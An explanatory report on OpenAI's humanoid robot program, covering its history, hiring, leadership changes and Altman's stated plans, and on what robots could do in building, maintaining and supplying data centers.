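# Where OpenAI's Humanoid Robot Is Expected to Work

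## What is OpenAI building, and how far along is it?

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, is developing a humanoid robot, a roughly human-shaped machine that usually has two arms and a torso and moves on legs or sometimes wheels. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, is aiming for a first public demonstration in 2027. For now, public knowledge of the project comes from Altman's interviews, job advertisements, a warehouse lease and what employees have told reporters. These sources make clear that OpenAI has started work on its own robot joints and has run a sizable data-collection operation since early 2025. How much of a complete robot exists is not public. In November 2026 the company dissolved the stand-alone team behind the project but kept the project itself, according to Shao's *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (2026).

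### The parts of a humanoid, and how it learns to move

Each joint of a humanoid has an actuator, a unit that combines an electric motor, gearing and sensors. A small motor spins fast but turns with little force, so the gears trade speed for strength. The sensors measure the joint's angle and often the load on it. A high gear ratio lets a light motor lift a heavy arm, but it makes the joint hard to push back from outside, a drawback when a hand meets an object sooner than expected. The battery limits how long the robot can work between charges, and the actuators must carry its weight. Cameras, microphones and touch sensors register the surroundings, and motion sensors track the robot's balance.

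The robot policy is the trained model that turns all these measurements into movements. Many times a second, it takes in the latest images and joint positions and outputs the next small movement. A traditional welding robot needs no such model, because an engineer programs a fixed path and the car door always arrives in the same place. A fixed path wouldn't work for folding shirts, because each crumpled shirt lies differently.

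One way to train a policy is to have it copy people. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance while a computer records the camera and joint readings at each moment, along with the movement the operator chose. Training then adjusts the policy so that, given the same readings, its movements match the operator's as closely as possible across all the recordings. Nobody has to write rules for the task. But if the robot drifts into a position that no operator recorded, its next movement is likely to be less accurate, which takes it further from the recorded positions, and the errors build up. Operators are therefore paid to repeat each task many times, with different objects and starting points, and to record how to recover from mistakes.

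Simulation is a cheaper way to gather training experience. A policy can be trained on a virtual robot through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward for success. Thousands of virtual robots can run at once, and none of them breaks. But every simulator models friction, weight and contact slightly inaccurately, and a policy that has adapted to those errors may fail on a real machine. Engineers call this the sim-to-real gap, and OpenAI's first robotics team became known for narrowing it.

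### From a robot hand to Figure and back

An OpenAI research plan from 2016 listed a robot that could do basic housework, as the Chinese journalist 宋 recounts in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (2026). In 2018 the team presented Dactyl, a robot hand that turned a block to a requested orientation, and on October 15, 2019 it released a video of the hand manipulating a Rubik's cube. The researchers had trained the hand's control policy in simulation using a method they called automatic domain randomization, which continually changed the friction, the mass of the objects and the mechanics of the hand. The idea is that a policy that works in many slightly different simulations has a fair chance of working in the real world. To test this, the researchers put a glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together and prodded it with a plush giraffe, and the hand made mistakes but kept going.

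OpenAI nevertheless gave up the work. Shao says it wound the team down in 2020. The news came out in 2021, and The Robot Report dates the closure to that July. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI cofounder, still defended the team's approach, but he cited the shortage of robot data and saw other methods as a more efficient path to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-like AI). Language models could learn from text that people had already written, but nobody had a comparable store of recorded robot movements.

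For the next few years OpenAI took part in robotics through other companies. Its Startup Fund led a $23.5 million investment round in 2023 for 1X, a Norwegian firm that has since released a home robot, and in February 2024 OpenAI joined a $675 million round for Figure, an American maker of humanoids. Both sums come from 钛媒体's *OpenAI 曾说只做大脑，如今招了 27 个制造身体的员工*, a Chinese article of October 2026 that has shaped much of the discussion of the project. Under the Figure deal, OpenAI was also to build specialized models for Figure's robots, probably based on its GPT language models, Fortune (2024) reported. Thirteen days after the signing, Figure showed a robot that could hold a conversation using an OpenAI model.

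Figure ended the partnership in February 2025. Its founder, Brett Adcock, argued that a robot company cannot outsource its AI for the same reason it cannot outsource its hardware. In March 2026 he added that OpenAI could not keep up the daily and weekly presence that physical hardware demands, and preferred to use simulation instead. Adcock is a competitor, and his account of the split makes Figure's strategy of building everything itself look good. But OpenAI has moved in the same direction. It had begun to rebuild a robotics team in 2024, according to Shao, or in January 2025, according to The Decoder, and this time it was hiring people to build robot bodies as well as AI models.

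### The laboratory and the warehouse

The best-documented part of the new program is its data collection. *Inside OpenAI's renewed push into robotics*, a January 2026 investigation by Business Insider, described a San Francisco laboratory that opened in February 2025 and employed about 100 data collectors to train robotic arms to do household tasks. They worked in three shifts around the clock and steered the arms with GELLOs, 3D-printed controllers that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley introduced in 2023. A GELLO is a small replica of the robot's arm, and when the operator bends the replica, the real arm follows. 钛媒体 reports that each GELLO costs less than $300 and that contract workers guide the arms to drop a rubber duck into a cup, put bread into a toaster and fold clothes.

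The laboratory had roughly 100 collectors as of January 2026, having more than quadrupled in size since its launch, according to reporting that month. *OpenAI Builds Humanoid Robotics Lab, Expands More Than Fourfold Since Launch* (2026), from TMTPost, the English edition of the Chinese outlet 钛媒体, gives the same figures. 钛媒体 itself says the workforce grew from about 100 contract workers to more than four times that number, which looks like a misreading.

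An arm on a bench is also far short of a humanoid. Recordings of this kind can teach grasping, placing and folding, but they contain no data on walking or on staying upright while the arms carry a load. People familiar with the laboratory told TMTPost in January that robotics hardware was exploratory work for OpenAI and not central to its mission.

OpenAI has since taken on much more space by leasing a building at the Portside Commerce Center in Richmond, California, across the bay from San Francisco. The building has 202,371 square feet of warehouse (about 18,800 square meters) and a small office section, and had stood empty since its previous tenant, a battery startup, collapsed in 2024. Claw Times points out that the lease does not specify what OpenAI will do there, but robotics is the likely use. The company had told employees in December 2025 that it planned a second robotics laboratory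 in Richmond, and it advertised for a "robotics operator" in the city. Only 钛媒体 reports that the lease was signed on March 9, 2026 and that the building has an electrical supply of more than 14,000 amperes. The article concludes from the power supply that OpenAI will put computing clusters and robot test stands in the same building, but this is a guess.

### What the job openings reveal

OpenAI's job listings give more detail about the robot's body than Altman has. 虎嗅's *OpenAI 重新造机器人* (2026) counted 11 robotics openings in May 2026 and 27 by September 19. This is consistent with the 23 on OpenAI's own careers page in mid-August and the 27 that 钛媒体 found in October. Base salaries ran from $177,000 to $500,000. According to Cross (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Robotics Engineers Base Salaries Up to $500K*, the top salary was for a machine learning engineer who would build the data systems for robot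 training. That job addresses the data shortage that had closed the first team.

Three of the August openings were for actuator designers: one for the whole unit, one for the motor's electromagnetic design and one for the gears. OpenAI would not need a gear designer if it meant to buy finished joints from a supplier. By October it was also hiring an engineer to build actuator test equipment and a program manager to coordinate the work. The manager's job, described in *Technical Program Manager, Actuators*, runs from early prototypes through engineering validation and reliability testing to readiness for production, which shows that OpenAI intends to take its actuators that far. It is not known how many of those stages they have passed, but OpenAI was still recruiting the designers in October 2026, so it had probably not finished the design.

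Guy Hoffman, a professor of mechanical and aerospace engineering at Cornell University, read all 27 job descriptions for Business Insider. According to 钛媒体, he concluded that OpenAI is assembling a team to design a custom robot. Mentions of laser rangefinders and batteries faintly suggested a mobile robot without a cable, but he could not tell whether it would have legs or wheels. The small number of electronics jobs suggested to him that OpenAI would buy standard cameras, microphones and laser scanners. There is some doubt about this last point, because the August list included a mechanical engineer for sensing, and Maginative's *OpenAI Posts New Hardware Robotics Jobs* had reported plans for custom sensors when OpenAI first advertised hardware positions.

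Hoffman's caution about legs seems right. In its actuator advertisement, OpenAI refers to "a broad range of robotic form factors" and never uses the word "humanoid". In earlier advertisements, it mentioned limbs, which could be arms, and sought engineers with experience designing systems made in the millions. The evidence for a humanoid comes from Altman and company statements. The hiring is equally consistent with a two-legged robot or a torso on a wheeled base.

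Other openings are for work on turning laboratory robots into products. In August OpenAI was looking for a lead safety engineer, a field engineer, an inventory manager and a commercial lawyer for robotics, as well as a designer of soft goods (fabric and padding). In January it had invited American manufacturers to help it make consumer devices, robots and data center equipment in its *Request for Proposals (RFP) U.S. Hardware Manufacturing* (2026). It wanted motors, among other parts, but gave no budget or timetable, as Bloomberg noted in *OpenAI Seeks US Suppliers for Planned Robotics, AI Device Push* (2026).

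### Who runs the project now

The leadership of OpenAI's robotics group changed more than once in 2026. gentic.news reported that the hardware chief had left. By September the head of robotics was Aditya Ramesh, known for the image generator DALL-E and for work on the video generator Sora. The group grew out of Ramesh's research on simulating the physical world, and it took in the Sora team after OpenAI shut down that app.

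On November 13, 166 days after Altman announced OpenAI Robotics, Shao revealed that the company had reorganized it. The robotics researchers moved into the main research organization under Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and the applied robotics and hardware staff joined a larger division under Greg Brockman, the company's president. OpenAI told Shao that this would speed up the work because its general-purpose models had proved able to control robots directly. Cost may also have played a part. The company reportedly lost $10.9 billion from operations in its latest quarter, and Altman had told staff the year before to drop "side quests." David Schnurr, an OpenAI engineer, replied to doubters that 15 robotics positions were still open (钟, 2026, *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队*), a little over half the October number. OpenAI may have filled some positions and withdrawn others, so the drop alone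 does not prove a retreat. However, the people who train the policy and the people who build the joints now report to different executives, and Adcock had complained that these two kinds of work cannot be kept apart.

### Why a human shape?

Altman argues that a humanoid robot is a good bet because people made the world for human bodies. Door handles, stairs, shelves and tools are designed for someone of a certain height with two hands, and a robot of that shape could use them without any rebuilding. The argument is strongest where a robot has to do many different jobs in places that nobody will adapt for it. It is weaker on flat floors, where wheeled robots are simpler and do not fall over.

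It also supports hands better than legs. Skild, an American company that makes models for other firms' robots, has said that 90 percent of its revenue comes from manipulation and only 10 percent from moving the lower body, according to 钛媒体. Jonathan Hurst, a cofounder of the humanoid maker Agility, raised a different objection in October 2026. Hurst thinks that giving a robot a human outline is the easy part, and that the outline may be worth little if its makers do not understand the physics behind what a human body does.

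In an interview with Fortune, Altman called the details of the robot's design less important than "the brain that makes the robot work," and Parvez's *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* (2026) describes the brain as the harder problem. OpenAI is still recruiting gear designers, which makes sense if the body matters mainly for the data it provides for training the brain. A joint that senses and controls force precisely yields better recordings of delicate work, and 虎嗅 and 钛媒体 both explain OpenAI's hardware effort along these lines. 钛媒体 also suggests that the first robots will be used to collect OpenAI's own data rather than sold. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but it would explain why there is no production target.

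OpenAI has not published a design for the robot or given its height, weight, payload, battery life or price. It has not named a manufacturing partner or a customer, or said how many robots it plans to build.

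## Where has OpenAI said its robots will work, and when?

OpenAI has not published a deployment schedule. Public information about where its robots will work comes mainly from a hiring post and four interviews from Altman, all dated between May and October 2026. In them, he puts infrastructure, particularly data centers, first and treats a personal robot for everyone as a distant goal. The only year he gives is 2027, for a demonstration.

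### A hiring post and a forecast

Altman announced OpenAI Robotics at the end of May in a post on X that invited engineers to apply. The engineers would help "program and manufacture robots that are useful for society" (Ticong, 2026, *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI’s Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push*). In the short term, the robots were to support skilled workers who build infrastructure. For the longer term, Altman imagined "everyone having a personal robot doing anything they need."

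"Infrastructure" could cover power lines and water mains as well as data centers. Neither Ticong nor The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* reports Altman naming data centers, factories or a humanoid at this point. Ticong concluded that the first robots would be closer to job sites than to living rooms, which is a fair reading of "skilled workers." The Decoder judged the personal robot to be many years away and suspected that OpenAI might mainly want the training data. Altman gave no date for the first robots or the personal robot.

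Altman next addressed timing in an interview with the investor Patrick O'Shaughnessy on the podcast *Invest Like the Best*, released on July 28. 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* summarized and translated it for Chinese readers. Altman expected robotics to have a moment like the release of ChatGPT within two to three years, which means by mid-2028 or mid-2029. It would count only if ordinary people could give a robot an instruction and see it carry out the task. A video of a robot dog would not be enough. The AI Corner's *Sam Altman* adds that the person giving the command need not be in the same room.

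This forecast was about robotics in general, so another company's robot could fulfill it. A laboratory could also fulfill it by letting the public send commands to its robots over the internet, without putting a robot in anyone's workplace or home.

Altman said in the same interview that OpenAI had to train good models, produce chips and computer racks with partners, and find land, electricity and buildings for them. Eventually, or perhaps soon, he said, it would also have to make robots that automate the production of power, chips and the rest of the supply chain. He had just admitted that OpenAI had taken on too many projects and had cut back to its core business of selling AI. A robot that makes computing cheaper fits that business better than one that folds laundry, which may be why he later talked about data centers instead of infrastructure in general.

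### September: the humanoid becomes official

Altman said on *Sources*, a podcast by the journalist Alex Heath, that OpenAI will build a humanoid robot. The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, dates the episode to September 2. Mossalgue dates it to August 26 and calls it a TIME interview in *Altman says OpenAI will build humanoids, opening a path beyond software*. The first press reports appeared on September 3, so the episode was more likely released on September 2, and it may have been recorded on August 26. Only paying subscribers can play the full episode, Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*, so most of the public knows it through the few sentences other outlets quoted.

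When Heath asked whether OpenAI was developing humanoids or machines for data centers, Altman answered "Both," according to humanoid.guide's *OpenAI confirms it will build its own humanoid robot*. He added, "We will definitely do a humanoid. We will do other form factors as well."

In that exchange, Heath distinguished humanoids from data center machines, and Altman accepted the distinction. The Chinese technology site IT之家, which reported the conversation in more detail, wrote that OpenAI will design other robots for particular uses where a human shape brings no practical advantage, and that Altman mentioned data center robots of different shapes as an example. The Paper likewise wrote that OpenAI would develop special data center robots alongside the humanoid. A humanoid could still end up working in a data center, but if OpenAI's first robots appear there, they may not look like people.

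Altman was most enthusiastic about personal robots, but least specific about them. He thought that "everyone should have a personal robot" (Koetsier, 2026, *OpenAI Is Making A Humanoid Robot*), and he told Heath he would like one himself for the things he doesn't want to do. However, IT之家 paraphrases him as saying that humanoids are unlikely to enter ordinary households soon, and that he would rather use robots for industrial work such as building and maintaining data centers. Maintenance was a new addition, since the May post had been about building. Koetsier noted that there was still no prototype or shipping date.

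### The Fortune interview and the remark about streets

Nine days after the podcast, on Friday, September 11, Altman gave a year in an hour-long interview with Alyson Shontell, the editor-in-chief of Fortune. The magazine put the video online the next day with an article, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026). The two met in San Francisco, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s exclusive interview with Fortune’s Alyson Shontell* (Shontell, 2026), which was published in a Fortune newsletter the following Monday.

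The wording of Altman's remark is less certain than its date. The September 12 article covers the risks of AI and OpenAI's plans to go public, and doesn't mention robots. The remark spread through other outlets, often in translation. On the Israeli news site ynet, גינזבורג (2026), in *ChatGPT מקבל גוף*, quotes Altman in Hebrew as expecting a cool, excellent demonstration in 2027. The second half of the remark, that a few more years will pass before such robots walk around the streets, is a paraphrase, so its exact verbs are weak evidence of Altman's own wording.

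Altman may have literally meant robots on public sidewalks, among pedestrians and traffic, which leaves open how soon they might work indoors. He may also have meant that robots would be common enough to be an everyday sight, as one might say that electric cars are "on the streets" now. In that case, the delay applies to homes and shops as much as to sidewalks.

Altman's remark about the street seems more likely to be figurative. He was tempering expectations right after promising a demonstration, and he didn't propose any street work for robots in his other statements. If so, the remark isn't evidence that OpenAI plans a separate street stage after factories and homes. "A few more years" is also vague. If it means three years, the date would be 2029 counting from the interview or 2030 counting from the demonstration.

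The remark is also easy to date too late, because the coverage came in two rounds. The Russian technology site iXBT.com reported the humanoid announcement on September 13. Fortune published a magazine article from the same interview, Shontell's *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?* (2026), on October 5, and more robot coverage followed, from Parvez on October 17 and several others in the following days. Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Announces Humanoid Robot Debut For 2027* (2026) mistakenly described the two September interviews as a single episode of "Sources", which it called a Fortune podcast hosted by Shontell.

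### October: robots that build data centers

Altman was most explicit about a workplace on October 29, on *Cheeky Pint*, a podcast hosted by John Collison, a cofounder of the payments company Stripe. OpenAI will direct its robotics program at building data centers, according to *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026). Altman called "self-replicating data centers," which would be built by AI-controlled robots, "within grasp." He described robots that run chip factories, make turbines or solar panels, and build the data centers. According to the podcast's summary, in *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), the episode explains "how robotics will scale future gigawatt data centers."

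Collison doubted that labor was the main bottleneck and asked whether permits and parts were holding up data centers more. Altman answered that robots could also make the missing parts, which would end the shortage "over a long period of time." Constantin's account contains no more specific timing. Altman's answer also didn't address permits.

In the May hiring post, robots would support skilled workers who were building something. Five months later, the plan was for robots to do the building and also run the factories that supply it. Altman may have been describing an early step the first time and a later one the second, but he never said how OpenAI would get from one to the other. Constantin also does not report him saying that these robots would be humanoids.

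When OpenAI moved the robotics group into larger divisions in November, its stated reason was about what its models could do with robots, not where the robots would work.

### Where the reported order comes from

On October 20, גינזבורג reported that OpenAI's robots would go first to factories and data centers and perhaps later to homes, citing Altman's conversation with Heath on *Sources*. Ubergizmo reported the same day that the first production units would go to industrial infrastructure and construction, and that home robots were still years away. It named no source for that order.

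The plan to put robots to work on infrastructure first and offer a personal robot later goes back at least to a public post in May by Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. None of these articles cites an unnamed insider for that order. The plan for data centers is also well sourced, because Altman spoke about them to Heath in September, and in July he already wanted robots to automate the supply chain behind them.

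Factories have the weakest support of the three. humanoid.guide paraphrases Altman's comments on the *Sources* podcast as putting "industrial infrastructure and manufacturing" ahead of households. The article is undated, but it probably predates the Fortune interview because it leaves out the 2027 demonstration. It relies on reports by Forbes and Gadget Review, so "manufacturing" is at best a secondhand rendering of what he said. The ynet article credits the same podcast, but its mention of factories may be a slip. Factories appear in the opening lines, but later, citing "the reports," the article gives the first jobs as setting up facilities and operating data centers. "Factories" and "facilities" are different words in Hebrew too, and the second is closer to Altman's infrastructure.

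Nine days after the ynet article, Altman himself brought up factories on *Cheeky Pint*, by which he meant plants that make chips, turbines and solar panels, all of which serve data centers. He did not promise a robot for car assembly or warehouses, where other companies are trying out their humanoids.

The "perhaps" in front of homes understates Altman's position. He has been quite firm that he wants everyone to have a personal robot, and leaves only the date open. By his account, OpenAI wants to start with infrastructure and data centers, sees factories as part of the same effort, and is aiming for homes later.

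This sequence is a statement of priorities, and Mossalgue calls it "unconfirmed as a product roadmap." That caution still holds after the October interview, because Altman added detail about the goal but none about products or customers. He was ranking uses for OpenAI's robots in general, though many reporters apply the order to the humanoid. According to humanoid.guide, OpenAI has not disclosed the humanoid's first application.

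### A demonstration is not a product launch

The 2027 date is for a demonstration of a prototype, not for a robot that anyone will be able to buy, as גינזבורג stresses. In a demonstration, one machine has to do something impressive once, in a room engineers have prepared and with engineers standing by, whereas a customer needs it to work every day and needs spare parts and support when it doesn't. Mossalgue suggests that before ordering, an infrastructure operator would want to know which jobs the robot completes, how often a person has to intervene, and how much useful work it does between interruptions. The operator can't learn the last two from a short performance on a stage.

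Nothing in the record suggests that sales will follow soon after a demonstration. OpenAI's robot hand with the Rubik's cube was a celebrated demonstration but never became a product. Tesla, which has far more manufacturing experience, began producing its Optimus humanoid about five years after announcing the program. It missed a target of roughly 10,000 units in 2025 and had not shipped any to customers when Forbes looked into it, humanoid.guide reports. If OpenAI took as long from its announcement in 2026, production would begin around 2031. One competitor's delay is a poor basis for a forecast, though, and OpenAI may be faster because it can learn from others and buy parts that did not exist when Tesla started.

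A demonstration might not meet the test Altman set in July for the breakthrough he predicted. Unless members of the public could give the robot instructions themselves, the demonstration would be closer to the robot-dog video he dismissed. The two forecasts are compatible because OpenAI could show a prototype in 2027 and let people try one in 2028 or 2029. Altman also told Shontell that OpenAI will not list on the stock market until 2027. An impressive robot would be useful to the company that year even if it was not close to being a product.

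### The settings and who named them

The table covers Altman's statements and the press reports that go beyond them. "Humanoid?" indicates whether the speaker or writer meant a human-shaped robot.

| Setting | Who named it | How firmly | Date given | Humanoid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure construction | Altman, post on X, May 2026 | Stated as the near-term aim | None | Not specified |
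| Data centers | Altman, *Sources*, September 2, and *Cheeky Pint*, October 29 | Stated as a direction for the robotics program, with no customer or site | None | Unclear; Altman also plans robots of other shapes |
| Factories for chips, turbines and solar panels | Altman, *Cheeky Pint*, October 29 | Part of a long-range vision | None; parts shortages to ease "over a long period of time" | Not specified |
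| Factories in general | humanoid.guide and גינזבורג, both crediting Altman on *Sources* | Secondhand | Before homes, no year | Yes, according to גינזבורג |
| Homes | Altman, post on X, May 2026, and *Sources*, September 2 | Firm as a long-term goal, but unlikely soon | None | Probably, though Altman speaks of a "personal robot" |
| Public streets | Altman, Fortune interview, September 11 | A passing remark, perhaps figurative | A few more years, so roughly 2029 or 2030 | Yes |

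## What could robots do in and around data centers?

A data center is a building full of computers and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. The computers sit in steel cabinets called racks, which are about two meters tall. One common model is 1.2 meters deep, according to *How to Integrate Digital Twin and Virtual Reality in Robotics Systems?* (2023), a paper on robotic maintenance. Robots could help build the site, run it, or make its parts, such as chips, turbines and solar panels. So far, machines do many of the heavy and repetitive jobs, and people do nearly everything that involves cables. Several companies are testing robot arms on repairs, but no one seems to have published results from a humanoid working in a data center.

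### Building the site

Construction robots do best where they can repeat one movement over open ground. At Hyperion, Meta's largest data center project, 72-ton machines from Built Robotics are helping to build the solar power supply, according to *Meta’s Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots* (Ticong, 2026). Their work includes drilling holes. A solar farm needs long rows of supports, and surveyors fix the positions in advance, so the machines have few decisions to make.

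Machines can also move the racks. In 2023 Meta showed motorized carts that carry fully loaded racks of up to 1,500 kilograms and spare its staff the risk of injury, according to TechRadar's *Facebook is trialing robots that can autonomously move massive computer racks*. Jtec makes the carts, which warehouses already used. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* reported in September 2026 that rack-moving robots had since started working at Meta's sites in Iowa and Virginia.

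A cart can move a rack, but someone still has to line it up with its neighbors, secure it, and connect the power, network and cooling. These connections are getting harder to make. According to partners at the venture capital firm a16z, whose comments 董 summarizes in *顶尖风投a16z*, racks that once drew 5 to 10 kilowatts are heading for 100 to 150. Air cannot carry away that much heat, so new racks need liquid cooling, and installers have to fit hoses as well as cables. The new racks are also heavy enough to need stronger floors.

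AI computers need many more network connections because thousands of chips exchange data while working on one problem. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots are not equipped for the intensive cabling in Nvidia's GB300 systems, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026). Altman's plan would require this kind of installation work, which remains one of the least automated parts of the job.

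### Keeping it running

Once a data center is open, its technicians look for faults and replace what has failed. Often they only need to switch a server off and on again or "reseat" a component, which means pulling it out and pushing it back in to restore the electrical contact. Replacing a drive is fairly easy to automate when it slides out of a slot at the front, because the slot never moves. Replacing a server is harder because it is heavier and has cables attached, which can hang almost anywhere.

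Meta is testing several machines on these jobs, according to current and former Meta workers cited by WIRED. The table combines TechRepublic's summary of WIRED's reporting with TechRadar's account.

| Machine | Site | Task | Status and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two two-armed robots from Watney Robotics | Altoona, Iowa | Swapping network cables | On trial since June 2025; supervised, and slower than technicians |
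| Kinova Gen3 robot arm | Not named | Switching servers off and on | On trial; no results published |
| ABB machines, apparently including an arm on a mobile scissor lift | Prometheus data center, New Albany, Ohio | Reseating components | On trial; no results published |
| Self-driving rack movers | Iowa and Virginia | Moving heavy racks | In use |
| Inventory robots | Several sites | Keeping track of equipment | In use; they can struggle with corners and cables |
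| Finger-like device | Not named | Pressing the power button on a Mac Mini or similar computer | In use |

The robots already in use carry things, count things or press a button, while those still on trial have to handle parts that a person installed by hand. More than a year after the cabling trial began, its robots still needed supervision, and nobody has published how often they fail or how long they take to swap a cable. Helen Oleynikova, the chief executive of Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that there had been "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution."

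One Meta worker estimated that a successful cable-swapping robot could eliminate up to 80 percent of the workload in some roles. TechRadar reported a much bigger claim, that robots could replace 80 percent of the technicians. Meta has not confirmed the estimate or announced a timetable for wider use, according to tbreak. If the worker is roughly right, cables take up most of the day in those roles, and a robot that can't handle them would save little labor.

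Some of the other problems look easier to fix. The inventory robots have grayscale cameras and cannot tell a green status light from a red one, so a color camera would help. Workers also have to move some machines between buildings themselves, and they complain that robots spend too long charging.

*CRAFT*, a Microsoft research group's web page, describes robots that handle transceivers, small plug-in modules that convert electrical signals to light and back. The modules sit close together behind thin cables. These cables hide the port from the camera and move when the robot touches them, so a plan based on the last camera image may already be wrong.

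The group used two robot arms for this. One holds a tool modeled on chopsticks, which slides between the cables and pushes them apart without gripping them. This opens a gap around the port so the second arm can insert the transceiver. Gripping each cable and moving it aside would be slower and could tangle it with its neighbors. The researchers tried the method on random cable arrangements, first in simulation and then with real arms, and completed the whole sequence in several cable environments.

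The last few millimeters are a separate problem, because the plug has to fit tightly and the gripper may block the camera's view. Microsoft's robots use force feedback for this step. When the plug touches the edge of the port, a controller turns the measured force into a small movement, so the arm yields instead of pushing harder. The robot searches this way until the plug lines up with the opening, then pushes it in. A robot using this method removed and replaced every connector on an Nvidia GB200-generation switch.

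That is a notable result for equipment so close to the GB300 systems that Meta considers too hard. But a switch is only one component, and cabling a whole system also requires routing each cable to the right place. Microsoft describes its success rate as high without giving a number. The exact rate matters because even a robot that succeeds 99% of the time would botch about ten connections in every thousand, and each one could put a working machine out of service.

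A person could help remotely when the robot gets stuck. *How to Integrate Digital Twin and Virtual Reality in Robotics Systems?* proposed a maintenance service that combines a robot with virtual reality and a digital twin (a virtual copy of the equipment). A technician could use such a service to handle difficult cases at several sites, which would reduce travel and waiting even if the robot never became fully independent.

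### Making the parts

Factories that make chips and solar panels are already highly automated. In a modern chip factory, vehicles on overhead rails carry sealed boxes of silicon wafers from one machine to the next. Solar panel factories use automated lines to join cells and assemble panels. In both, the product is small or flat and each step repeats thousands of times a day, so a human-shaped robot on the line would usually be slower than the equipment it replaced.

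People in these factories spend much of their time setting up, repairing and cleaning the machines. A humanoid would be more useful for this work than on the production line, but it would face the same difficulties as in a data center: tight spaces, delicate connectors and faults that differ each time. The equipment is also expensive, and a chip factory has to keep its air extremely clean, so the robot's joints and cable covers would have to shed almost no dust.

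Turbines are different because manufacturers make far fewer of them and the parts are large. Automated machines cut and shape the metal, but skilled workers still do much of the fitting and inspection. More flexible robots could take over some of that work. They would not replace the furnaces, casting molds and test stands, which also limit how many turbines a factory can make.

### A humanoid or a special-purpose robot?

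The simplest choice is a fixed arm beside the equipment it serves. It needs no battery, cannot fall over and its base stays in a known position, so it can be precise and cheap to run. But it reaches only a few racks, so a large data center would need many arms that sit idle most of the time. Rails partly solve this by letting one arm travel along a whole row. Tape libraries have used robots on rails for decades to fetch cartridges from a wall of slots. However, rails take up space, and the robot cannot leave them.

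Wheeled robots can go wherever the floor is flat, which includes most of a data center. They can carry a large battery low down, which makes them more stable, and a lift can raise an arm to the top of a rack. The ABB trial in Ohio appears to use this layout. For moving a 1,500-kilogram rack, a low cart is the only sensible choice of the four, since no humanoid could carry it.

Altman's case for the human shape has some force in a data center. Stairs, doors and ladders connect the halls to plant rooms and roofs, and the tools are made for hands. Meta's trials also support the case for a general-purpose robot, though the company may not have intended that. Meta is using or testing six kinds of machine for six kinds of task. Each needs its own spare parts, software and training, and some need a person to move them to the next building. A humanoid that could swap cables and then walk over to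 check a pump might be worth having even if it did each job more slowly than a specialized machine.

The same trials suggest that arms matter more than legs. The Watney robots have two arms, and Microsoft needed two for its transceiver experiment, one to hold the cables aside and one to insert the part. Two arms on a wheeled base would be enough for both tasks. Legs help only on stairs and uneven ground, and a robot on legs could fall next to expensive equipment.

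The owner of a data center can also change the building to suit the robot, which further weakens the case for a human shape. Ben Horowitz, a cofounder of a16z, expects the next generation of computing to make most existing data centers obsolete. He is promoting a new AI infrastructure fund, so he has reason to predict a rebuilding boom. But if companies build new sites, they can choose wide aisles, marked ports and connectors that a simple gripper can handle.

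Microsoft took this approach in Project Silica, which stores data in glass, by developing the library together with the robots that move the glass. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) takes it further, to data centers in space, where no technician would be nearby. It recommends dedicated machines and supervised or remotely operated robots for standard replacement work, along with standardized connections, replaceable cooling panels, and robots that can recover other robots. No such machines have serviced an orbital data center yet, and legs would be of no use in weightlessness, but the advice on standard parts would also work on the ground.

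At least one company, the American firm Hyperscale Data, plans to put humanoids to work in its own data center in Michigan, according to ServerNews' *Hyperscale Data откроет «школу» для роботов-гуманоидов в собственном ЦОД* (2026). Its subsidiary Omnipresent Robotics was due to start producing the first 30 robots, a model called OPR-R2, in the third quarter of 2026. The headline calls the site a "school" for the robots, which suggests that training them is part of the purpose. As of June, this was still a plan, so it doesn't yet show that humanoids can do the work.

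OpenAI also plans non-humanoid robots, and the evidence favors those for today's data centers. The humanoid would be most useful for jobs that are too varied or too rare to justify a specialized machine.

### Why an owner might start here

A company that tries out robots in its own data center is both the developer and the customer. It can accept a slow robot, change the equipment to suit it and stop the trial at any time, without having promised anyone a finished product. Hyperscale Data is in this position. OpenAI is only partly in it because, as Constantin reports, it is still learning to build its own data centers.

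The surroundings also help. The floors are flat, the lighting is steady, and the owner controls the temperature and humidity. Thousands of racks may share the same design, so a movement that a robot learns at one rack is likely to work at many others. The few people present are mostly trained staff who can learn how the robot behaves. The owner can also set up a safeguarded area, which nobody may enter while the robot moves. A family kitchen offers few of these advantages. Even a slow robot may be worthwhile at night, when a failed server would otherwise wait for the next shift.

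A shortage of workers is another incentive to use robots. Francis Brennan, a Meta spokesperson, told Ars Technica that the country needed "more workers, not fewer," and Meta has started programs to train thousands of electrical, mechanical and plumbing workers a year. A company short of workers could use robots to open more sites with the same number of technicians. This would be easier to defend in public than layoffs, though the worker who spoke to WIRED was not reassured.

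### What could go wrong

The racks can be dangerous. The a16z partners describe a move to 800 volts of direct current, and they estimate that only about 2 percent of American electricians are certified for direct current. Unplugging a connector while current is flowing can cause an electric arc across the gap. Alternating current falls to zero many times a second, which helps the arc go out, but direct current does not, so the arc can last longer and do more damage. Because a camera cannot detect voltage, a robot needs another way to confirm that the power is off before it touches certain parts.

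In a liquid-cooled data center, a robot that catches a hose or leaves a coupling loose could also spill coolant on the equipment or cut off the flow to a rack. A 100-kilowatt rack produces about as much heat as 50 to 70 household space heaters, so it has to shut down quickly when cooling stops. The robot's battery can also catch fire, and if the robot falls, it may pull down cables or strike a rack.

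Any of these accidents could cause an outage, which may cost far more than the broken part. In AI training, many chips work on one calculation, and a failed connection can interrupt the work until the software recovers or restarts from a saved point. An owner therefore has good reason to let robots start with inspection, then repair machines that are already out of service, and only later go near working ones. If an AI model controls the robot, the owner also has to consider that the model will have physical access to the hardware that runs AI.

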